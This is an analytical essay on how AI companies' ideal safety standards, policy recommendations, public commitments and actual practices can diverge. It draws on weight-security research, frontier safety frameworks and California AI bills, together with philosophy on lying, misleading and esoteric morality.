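# The gap between AI companies' safety ideals and their public commitments

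## The four levels of a safety standard

Companies that develop advanced AI models describe the dangers they foresee, tell lawmakers what rules to adopt, and publish policies on how they will test and guard their own models. These statements often differ from one another and from what the companies' staff do. A company's leaders may think that a powerful model needs very strong protection, ask lawmakers for something much milder, promise something in between, and then fall short of the promise. Some of these differences are sensible and some are dishonest, and a reader can't tell which without first knowing which two levels to compare.

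An organisation's *ideal standard* is what it believes it would take to make the risk acceptably low, though it may never write this down. Its *recommendation* is what it publicly asks all developers or lawmakers to adopt. Its *commitment* is what it publicly promises to do itself, and its *practice* is what it actually does and enforces internally.

### An invented example

A hypothetical developer's newest model could do great harm in the wrong hands, so the developer has to protect the model's weights, the files that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND studied the theft of such files in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief with the weights can skip the training run, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, but can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

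The imaginary developer's ideal standard is that its weights must be safe from the hacking units of foreign governments. It recommends a law that would only require each AI company to publish a security plan. It commits to protecting its own weights against criminal groups. In practice, it has that protection on 80% of the servers that hold them.

On RAND's five-level scale of weight security, a system at Level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Under RAND's benchmarks, moving from Level 3 to Level 4 means going from two independent layers of security to four, putting critical protections into hardware, and making work considerably less productive and convenient for staff. In 2024,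 RAND did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer could therefore sincerely hold that level of protection as an ideal without being able to honestly promise it.

The law it supports sets no security level. A company with Level 1 security, which is enough to stop amateurs, could comply by publishing a plan that describes Level 1 security.

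Protecting only 80% of the servers may be a very large shortfall, because a thief needs just one copy of the weights. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a security system. If attackers can find and reach the other 20% of the servers, the protection on the rest does little to stop them.

Four levels make six pairs, and outsiders can see very few of the gaps between them.

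| Levels compared | Gap in the invented example | What an outsider needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and commitment | A published plan; protection from criminal groups | The company's public documents |
| Ideal and recommendation | Safety from states; a published plan | Evidence of what the company believes |
| Ideal and commitment | Safety from states; protection from criminal groups | Evidence of what the company believes |
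| Commitment and practice | Protection on every server; protection on 80% | An audit, a leak or a theft |
| Recommendation and practice | A published plan; partial protection from criminal groups | An inspection, though anyone can check whether the company has published a plan |
| Ideal and practice | Safety from states; partial protection from criminal groups | Evidence of belief, and an inspection |

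The only gap that public documents fully reveal is that the developer promises more than it asks of its competitors, which is also the gap that flatters it most. The documents do not show how far the safeguards on its servers fall short, partly because companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, as RAND acknowledges. An outsider who finds no evidence of a safeguard therefore cannot conclude that it is missing.

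Any of these gaps can also run the other way, so a gap does not always mean that a company is falling short of its ideals. A developer might ask for a law that makes every company defend against states, but promise less itself until the law passes because it cannot bear the cost alone. Its engineers might run stronger security than it has promised, so that a temporary lapse does not break the promise. To please a government or a large customer, a company might commit to more than it thinks necessary. It might also recommend a rule it considers excessive, because the rule would hurt smaller rivals more.

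### The main public promises

The best-known early promises by AI companies are in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the US government. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments concern labelling AI-generated content, reporting what systems can and cannot do, studying risks to society, and building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

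On weights, the companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". This commits them to making an effort, while the imaginary developer makes a stricter promise by naming an adversary that its protection has to stop. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly fits their business. They scored the signatories only on public disclosures and found little evidence on weight security, but they warn that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof.

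In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, went further. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France early the next year. The commitments cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. It also agreed to "not develop or deploy" a model if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds.

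The companies kept some discretion despite the strong wording. They assess for themselves whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. They may also withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, so officials may be able to see a gap that journalists cannot.

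As part of the Seoul promise, companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks, and anyone can easily check whether they did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to twenty. Six of the remaining eight had published no framework, according to METR's running list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

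A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. By METR's count, all twelve companies with such policies describe safeguards on the use of their models and eleven describe security for model weights, but nine state conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

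Frameworks began as voluntary documents and now have some legal weight. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework, and that California requires large developers to publish theirs.

Much of a typical framework consists of *if-then commitments*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key part of these documents. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, sets out their form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass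 destruction. He calls this ability a tripwire. Once a model has it, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, since the experiment would involve making the weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably could not manage the dangerous task. Developers can also leave a margin by bringing in the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near. Karnofsky sees the arrangement as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never, since the second group has to agree to little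 more than running the tests.

Until a model approaches the tripwire, a developer can honour an if-then commitment without having installed any of the promised safeguards, so outsiders comparing the commitment with practice can examine only its testing. The developer's own staff are usually the first to judge that a model has come close.

The "then" can also be loose. The Carnegie Endowment comparison shows that in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels of capability, while Google DeepMind left itself free to choose them case by case. Sentences that use the word "may" are looser still. Meta wrote in its framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, whereas xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Zhu counts both kinds of statement as commitments of different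 strengths, and ranks plain present-tense descriptions ("we test every model") among the strongest, because readers of a policy take them as standing promises. That seems right for policies, though it probably holds some drafters to more than they intended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague wording makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its word.

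### Companies and the people who work for them

To say that a company "believes" something is shorthand for the view of the people with authority to settle the question, normally the board or the chief executive. The company's ideal standard is their judgement. Other staff may disagree, and on some questions the company may have no settled view.

The Seoul commitments show how easily a reader can confuse these voices. The UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), summarised the agreed terms and then quoted a long list of supporters. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote as "we" and praised wide access to AI technology. His office entitled him to speak for Meta, so his remark is good evidence of Meta's position, but it did not add to Meta's commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser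 to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", but his remark does not show that xAI itself was recommending regulation.

RAND interviewed 32 people for its report on weight security, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It stated that the report did not necessarily represent the views of the interviewees' institutions. The fact that company employees helped RAND define Level 5 therefore does not show that any company considers it the ideal standard.

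A gap exists only if the company itself, rather than just one of its employees, holds a higher standard than the one it has promised. Suppose the imaginary developer has promised to protect its weights only from criminals, and one of its engineers writes online that the weights need protection from states. The developer has not contradicted itself, because the engineer was not speaking for it. If the chief executive writes the same sentence in a memo to the board, it is strong evidence of the company's ideal standard, and people outside the company may fairly ask why the public promise is lower.

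Three questions arise when a developer's levels differ. Must a company that believes in a strict standard also advocate it and follow it? When does a difference between levels deceive the people who rely on the company's statements? How should a developer describe its aims, promises and conduct so that nobody mistakes one for another?

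## Why an organisation may publicly ask for less than it thinks necessary

The philosopher Peter Singer publicly asks people to give far less to the poor than he thinks they ought to. His demanding view comes from an essay he wrote in 1971, when refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and medical care. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints it in full. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. In Singer's view, the duty is no weaker when the person in need is far away or when others could help. Taken strictly, the principle requires people in rich countries to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependents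 as much suffering as it relieved. He also offered a milder version, which lets people stop once they would have to give up anything morally significant, but he thought the strict one was correct.

In his book *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Singer asks financially comfortable people to give roughly 5% of their income. His scale for American taxpayers starts at 1% for those on $40,000 and rises in steps to half of any income above $53 million. The New York Review put its subscribers' median household income at $123,600, and its reviewer guessed that following Singer's principle literally would mean giving away more than half of that. On Singer's scale, the same household would give about $2,900. His own giving falls between the two. According to the review, he admits that he gives less than he thinks he should, and an earlier magazine profile put his giving at 20% of his income.

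Singer recommends the lower standard because he thinks people should advocate whatever level of giving "will raise the largest possible total". If he told everyone to give until they were nearly poor, few would do it, and some might give up on trying to live ethically at all. He notes that callers to American public radio stations give more when they hear about other people's large gifts, but only within limits. He treats what to advocate and what to do as separate questions. Human nature limits what he can expect of others, but he does not accept it as an excuse for himself. In the same chapter, he concedes to his readers that 5% falls far short of what his argument requires.

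In 1971 Singer was less friendly to this kind of reasoning. The philosophers Sidgwick and Urmson had argued that if a moral code is too demanding, ordinary people will stop obeying it altogether. Singer replied that standards themselves shape what people are willing to do. Where everyone regards a rich man who gives 5% as most generous, he wrote, a proposal to give away half will sound absurd. He called where best to draw the line a very difficult empirical question. He later proposed a scale on which comfortable people would give about 5%, and if he was right in 1971, this lower standard may make the higher one harder to accept.

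### From charity to legislation

An AI company that wants a law faces a similar choice. The imaginary developer wants its model weights to be safe from foreign governments. It could defend recommending a law that requires only a published security plan by pointing out that lawmakers are more likely to pass such a law. A short disclosure law gives opponents fewer provisions to attack, and the companies that might lobby against it have less to lose.

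The modest rule can also attract people who disagree about the danger. A legislator who thinks warnings about stolen models are exaggerated may see no harm in making companies publish a plan, but would not vote to make them rebuild their data centres.

An organisation may also ask for less because it doubts that companies could comply with more. RAND thought off-the-shelf products could not provide security against determined and capable states. If a law in 2024 had required that security, regulators would have had to shut down every developer or overlook the violations. Companies that see regulators overlook one rule may take the others less seriously.

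A developer that makes modest requests may also keep its access to the officials it wants to influence. Officials have limited time and may stop inviting someone whose proposals they consider hopeless.

These are all reasons for asking less of others, but none of them excuses the developer from protecting its own weights as well as it can, just as Singer's public scale does not settle how much he should give. Unlike Singer, who earns nothing if people adopt the lower standard, an AI company would have to obey the law it recommends and would save money if the law were lenient. A company that wants the strongest law it can get may therefore make the same recommendation to lawmakers as one that wants cheap compliance.

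### A numerical example

Suppose an organisation can ask for a demanding rule, which has a 10% chance of passing and would do 60 units of good, or for a modest rule, which has a 60% chance and would do 15. Multiplying the chance by the benefit gives 6 for the demanding rule and 9 for the modest one, so the organisation should ask for the modest rule.

That calculation covers only one vote. Suppose lawmakers return to the subject a few years later and vote on the demanding rule. The rule has a 10% chance of passing if the organisation has kept quiet about thinking it necessary, and a 20% chance if the organisation has said so from the start. The later vote is then worth 6 in the first case and 12 in the second.

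| What the organisation does now | First vote | Later vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the modest rule and keeps quiet about its demanding view | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Asks for the demanding rule | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Asks for the modest rule and states its demanding view | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Asking for the demanding rule is now better than asking for the modest one without saying that more is needed. Asking for the modest rule while openly saying that much more is needed is better than either. This openness may make the modest rule less likely to pass, because opponents could treat that rule as a first step towards the demanding one and fight it harder. Even so, the open request is still better than asking for the demanding rule unless the modest rule's chance of passing drops below 40%, and better than the modest request without the open statement unless that chance drops below 20%.

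These values depend heavily on the increase from 10% to 20%, which nobody can measure in advance. If speaking out raised the later chance to only 13%, the demanding request would be worth 13.8 and would again rank below the quiet modest one. The candid modest request would still rank first, at 16.8.

The model also treats the two votes as unrelated, when passing one law usually changes the prospects of the next. Officials who have enforced a modest law may find it easy to strengthen, or lawmakers may decide that they have dealt with the problem. If such complacency reduced the later chance of the demanding rule to below 15%, the candid modest request would have a lower total than the demanding one. The totals also count some benefits twice, because a law passed at the first vote would normally still be in force at the second. They give the same weight to a benefit today and a benefit in several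 years, which is a serious mistake if a catastrophe could happen in between. Finally, the model leaves out the harm a badly drafted law could do, and it assigns no value to honesty.

### Karnofsky's case for conditional pauses

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop if-then commitments, faced this choice in 2023. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at more than 10% if companies developed sufficiently advanced systems soon and on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would back a worldwide pause on general improvements to AI capabilities. The pause would also cover the hardware most useful for large training runs and the algorithmic advances that contribute most to new capabilities. He thought the world might need to stay paused or move forward in small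 steps for decades.

Karnofsky was unsure whether to campaign for an unconditional pause in AI development. He put his effort into responsible scaling policies, which promise a pause only under stated conditions, because he hoped for a much wider coalition. Some people consider the risks far-fetched, some expect safety research to keep up, and some care more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought that all of them could support a conditional pause, and that well-designed regulation would come more easily once they did. Accepting one set of conditions would not rule out stricter ones later.

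Another reason was his fear that a campaign for a full pause would succeed only in part. The numerical example leaves out this possibility because a rule there either passes or fails. If governments banned large training runs but let companies go on improving algorithms and building hardware, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought an American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, and that an executive order that the next administration was likely to overturn would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement.

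Karnofsky was candid that he wanted more than he was asking for. He said that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves, and that at least someone should be campaigning for a pause. He acknowledged that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, but thought the risk worth taking. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anthropic had published its own Responsible Scaling Policy the month before, so readers had good reason to assess his arguments on their merits rather than trust his judgement.

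Part of what he hoped for had happened by 2025, when most published frontier safety frameworks stated conditions for halting development. It is harder to know whether he gave up more than he needed to. One commenter on his post pointed to surveys suggesting considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would survive the job losses and stock market falls from a pause that extended to hardware.

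### Anthropic and OpenAI on proposed laws

California's SB 1047 was a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to adopt safety and security protocols, similar to frontier safety frameworks. An early version would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred.

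In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of a state committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators adopted all the amendments it proposed. It wanted to let companies decide what their safety protocols contained. Under its amendments, the state could act before a disaster only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a poor protocol would count against the company in court. Anthropic also wanted to abolish a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to give companies 15 days rather than 72 hours to report safety incidents.

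Anthropic's reasons were partly strategic. It thought that provisions that did little for safety had caused much of the opposition, and that a narrower bill could attract broader support. Under such a bill, sceptics could choose not to guard against catastrophes they did not believe in, but would be liable if they were wrong. Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to winning votes. It said that nobody had yet established the best safety practices, and that applying its own policy to a product launch for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities. A state agency might therefore prescribe the wrong measures. Someone who believes this can think that developers need very strong safeguards and that a law dictating them would be a mistake, so to that extent Anthropic was not asking for less than it thought necessary.

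Legislators adopted many of the amendments, which moved Anthropic from opposition to lukewarm approval. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024).

House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements to SB 1047 in a letter of 19 August, but still saw substantial problems with how it worked. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto the bill, calling its requirements premature and a duplication of federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Voters had seemed much keener, with 82% of Californians supporting its core provisions in polling reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

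Concessions help most with opponents who object to how strict a rule is. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and thought the California bill created an uncertain legal environment. A milder bill would not have satisfied OpenAI's preference for federal regulation. Anthropic also thought that, in theory, the federal government might be the best regulator, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. A company that opposes a state law while it waits for a federal one is relying on Congress to act, and outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's stated preference how likely it thought that was.

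Anthropic's 2025 proposals look more like a deliberate request for less. In its letter to Newsom, the company had called three things essential to any framework: transparency about safety practices, incentives to make those practices effective, and minimal collateral damage. It had warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Yet in July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a framework centred on disclosure. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) reported that it would cover only companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Unless Anthropic had changed its mind about incentives, it seems to have been recommending less than it considered essential.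 It did describe the proposals as "interim steps" while others worked out agreed standards, so lawmakers could infer that more should follow, but not how much.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. In a post shortly before then, it said it had long advocated a federal framework but backed the state law because it thought developers should be open about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also praised the law for leaving companies flexibility and sparing smaller ones. California had rejected SB 1047 before enacting SB 53, which relies on disclosure. This is some evidence that modest rules are more likely to pass, but it is weak because AI and the politics around it changed considerably between the two bills.

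In 2024 Anthropic also predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. In June 2026 it published new policy proposals, aimed mainly at the US federal government, and said it was more confident about some parts than others (Anthropic, 2026). Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement* described the change as a move towards "governance by permission", with targeted testing of models in four areas of risk. This behaviour is consistent with a plan to win a modest rule first and a stronger one later, or with a change of mind as models became more dangerous. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's leaders believed in 2025 to tell which it was.

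### Whether a mild request signals mild danger

In the numerical example, an organisation that keeps quiet leaves the later chance of the demanding rule at 10%. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, thinks keeping quiet does more damage than that. Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger from superhuman AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had advised people drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction, and was disappointed with the result.

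Soares noticed that politicians kept talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares thinks people judge the size of a danger partly by the size of the proposed response. In his view, listeners would expect advocates who really believed everyone would die to ask for more than annual safety reports, so they conclude that the danger is small or that something about the request is "fishy". He also thinks that people who talk only about AI-assisted bioweapons, while privately fearing something much worse, lose credibility they will need later.

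One of the bill's authors drew the opposite lesson from its defeat, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares conceded that the defeat fitted both explanations, and put more weight on the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements; five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. However, most of the elected officials they contacted declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. It is also much easier to endorse a book than to vote for a costly law. The endorsements are decent evidence that people will keep listening after a blunt warning, but little evidence on whether a demanding bill could pass.

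Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, challenged Soares in the comments. He thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and could not see who would have switched to supporting it. He attributed Washington's growing interest almost entirely to improvements in AI itself. Soares answered that political staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023. He also recalled, though he admitted hindsight might be affecting his memory, that he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass and had favoured it for its effect on later debate. The two men therefore largely agree about the first vote in the numerical example, but disagree about the later one and about how much early candour changes its odds.

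Soares accepts some modest requests. He approves of telling a senator plainly what one believes and then offering to cooperate where their interests overlap. He would even call it courageous for an AI executive to say that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building superintelligence because he would do it better than his rivals. He objects when people present a more palatable worry in place of the one that motivates them. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) apply a similar standard to safety staff at AI companies. They argue that employees who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) should say so publicly, though they could protect their political capital by not calling the current race insane.

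Soares's objection is still a problem for anyone who makes a modest request while being candid about their fears. Someone who warns of extinction and then asks for a published security plan has to explain why the request is so small. Karnofsky explained his reasons at length, saying that he wanted a broad coalition and feared a botched pause. Without such an explanation, candour might make the modest rule look stranger and reduce its chance of passing.

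### Working as a moderate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris argues for making modest requests because doing so keeps the person asking well informed. He mostly works on fairly cheap measures that AI companies could take with a small safety budget, and on persuading the companies to increase that budget a little. The people he needs to persuade know the technology well, so they notice when he bluffs, and he often learns from them. Because his requests are specific, he can also see whether anyone acts on them. Campaigners for radical change mostly address people who know little about AI, which he thinks rewards slogans and shows of confidence.

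This is a stronger version of the argument about access, since access brings knowledge as well as influence. Access also lets Shlegeris say most of his more provocative things privately, to the people who need to hear them. That is convenient for him, but if only company staff hear a demanding view, it will do little to prepare voters or legislators for a demanding law.

He does not claim these advantages show that moderates are right about strategy. He agrees that people who work with AI companies can become too friendly towards them, and believes that working inside one poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. He works outside these companies, but the people who write their policy recommendations are usually on their payroll, so his defence applies less well to them.

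Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds reasonable to the people around them. He cited staff at the funder Open Philanthropy who, by his account, in 2021 still gave 2050 as their median estimate for the arrival of AGI. Another commenter objected that a person can hold extreme views while making modest requests. That is true, but doing so for years may be hard. Someone who argues for a modest rule every day, among colleagues who do the same, may slowly come to think it is enough. The gap between the ideal standard and the recommendation would then close because the ideal had fallen, and the company could sincerely tell lawmakers that it was asking for everything it thought necessary.

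## When stating a lower standard misleads

An organisation can ask for less than it thinks necessary without saying anything false. A developer can support a law that requires companies to publish their security plans, describe the law accurately, and still leave lawmakers thinking that a published plan will protect AI models from theft. Whether the developer has deceived them depends on what it said, what it left out and what it meant them to believe.

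### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. On the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes this is false. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Under this definition, a company that sincerely but wrongly says its security is complete has not lied.

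People can also mislead with true statements. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. The philosopher Jennifer Saul gives the example of Bill Clinton's remark "There is no improper relationship", which he put in the present tense so that people would think there had never been one. On Saul's definition, this was not a lie, because Clinton only implied the false claim, and a liar has to say it in a setting where they take themselves to be vouching for its truth.

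Someone who withholds information makes no statement about it, so they are not lying under the traditional definition, but philosophers disagree about whether they are deceiving anyone. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought a person could deceive by allowing someone else to acquire or keep a false belief. Suppose an employee reads that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, and a colleague who knows the board forced him out for mismanaging funds says nothing. On their account, the colleague's silence can count as deception. James Mahon has proposed a narrower definition, under which a deceiver must intentionally cause or sustain a false belief by bringing about the evidence for it. Hiding a newspaper so that someone never hears of a distant earthquake leaves that person ignorant of it without giving them a false belief.

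A lawmaker who has never thought about the theft of model weights is ignorant in this sense. Suppose the same lawmaker hears a developer endorse a law on published plans and concludes from this that such plans will stop foreign governments from stealing weights. The lawmaker is now mistaken, and even on Mahon's narrow definition, the developer may have deceived the lawmaker if it wanted the lawmaker to believe this.

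The hypothetical developer described earlier wants model weights to be safe from foreign governments but recommends only a published plan. It promises protection from criminal groups, which it has in place on 80% of its servers. Small changes in wording would put these statements in different categories.

| What the developer says | What it knows or believes | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| "A published plan is enough to keep weights safe." | A plan alone would not stop states | Lied |
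| "Every server holding our weights can resist criminal groups." | A fifth of the servers cannot | Lied |
| "We have installed protection that can resist criminal groups." | A fifth of the servers do not have it | Misled with a true statement |
| "We support a law on published security plans." | The law would leave weights exposed to states | Withheld its view, and perhaps deceived |

The table covers cases where whoever speaks for the company knows the facts and wants the audience to draw the obvious conclusion. Suppose instead that a press officer falsely says every server has the protection, having never asked how many do. The press officer doesn't believe the claim is false, so it isn't a lie under the traditional definition. It is a lie under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, which requires only that someone vouch for a false statement they don't believe to be true, even if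 they have no view either way. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map for ethics, also discusses Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which means speaking with indifference to the truth. Much corporate language about "industry-leading" security probably fits that description.

PhilPapers' *Lying vs Misleading* notes that philosophers dispute whether lying is worse than misleading. One reason to think lying is worse is that a misled listener drew the false conclusion themselves and could have asked another question. That partly excuses misleading an equal, but it is a poor excuse for a developer that knows how attackers steal model weights and is talking to a legislator who does not know what to ask.

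### Esoteric morality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that withholding a moral standard could sometimes be a duty. He was a utilitarian, so he judged acts, including the act of publicising a standard, by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that enlightened utilitarians could live by refined and complicated rules that might be dangerous for the rest of society. He concluded that it could be right to do something and recommend it privately, even when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. It could also be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another, or to do in secret what it would be wrong to do in public. He added that this doctrine should itself be kept secret. Philosophers call his position *esoteric morality*.

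*Secrecy in consequentialism* (De Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010; published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013) defends Sidgwick and works through his passage clause by clause. In one example, people publicly promote giving 10% of income to charity but think that they themselves should give much more. If someone asks them privately how much to give, and they know that this person is one of the few who could meet the higher standard, they should say what they really think. In another example, a general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children. If other soldiers heard that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general's mercy is right only if it stays secret.

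De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could kill one patient on the operating table and use the organs to save four others. They accept that if perfect secrecy were certain, a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would have to call the killing right. But real surgeons can't be certain of secrecy, so the two philosophers think it is probably better to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider such a killing.

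An AI company could rarely count on secrecy either. Its directors, lawyers and policy staff all need to know why it supports a modest law, and any of them might leave or talk to a journalist. If lawmakers found out that the company had privately thought the law inadequate, they might distrust its next warning. So even under the most permissive of these theories, a company has little justification for hiding its ideal standard unless the expected benefit outweighs the risk of exposure.

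Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. He objected to the idea of an enlightened few deciding which moral truths everyone else can handle. A developer that hides its ideal standard makes a similar decision about how much danger lawmakers can handle hearing about. It has less standing to do so than a governor had, because those lawmakers are responsible for regulating it.

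De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that paternalism and duplicity are not always wrong, and that even Catholic moral theology, which is strict about lying, has allowed some duplicity. When a feverish patient asks about their temperature, a Catholic text on medical ethics advises the nurse to say that it is normal today, and to add silently that it is normal for someone in that condition. Many people would forgive the nurse for trying to spare the patient distress. A developer's silence about a weak law might serve the public if it helps the law pass, but it also spares the developer from stricter regulation. The developer's judgement that silence is for the best therefore deserves much less trust than the nurse's.

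John Rawls rejected esoteric morality at a more basic level. He held that moral principles must meet a *publicity condition*, meaning that people who hold them could declare them openly. In his theory, principles are the terms of an agreement, and people cannot agree to terms they are not allowed to know. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, describes the condition as requiring that moral rules be suitable for teaching, for guiding behaviour and for justifying it to others. Hooker had earlier condemned Sidgwick's proposal as wrong even if it would do the most good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that ethics is about what a person ought to do, and that building publicity into its definition rules out some answers before anyone has considered them. The two sides are closer than they look, since Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, reports that de Lazari-Radek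 and Singer concede that rules should form people's procedure for making moral decisions.

Rawls was writing about ethical principles, so applying his condition to a lobbying strategy is a stretch. The condition is still useful here because it only requires an organisation to be able to declare the rule it follows, not to publish everything it believes. A developer could announce, "We ask for the strictest law that we think can pass, and we say so when we think that law falls short." If its rule were instead to ask for that law and let lawmakers assume it was enough, the developer could not announce the rule, because lawmakers would stop making that assumption.

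Singer's own conduct is more open than his theory requires. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, calls Singer's softer public standard a "noble lie", a term associated with the myth that philosopher-rulers teach citizens in Plato's *Republic*. But Singer published his demanding view in 1972 and acknowledges it in the book that recommends the softer one. A company following his example would have to state its ideal standard in the same document as its recommendation.

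### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They said they had heard many researchers, investors and politicians reason that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but is infeasible, so it is better to advocate something feasible. By this reasoning, anyone who states an extreme belief will lose influence over the feasible proposal, so it is wise to be tactical while avoiding outright lies.

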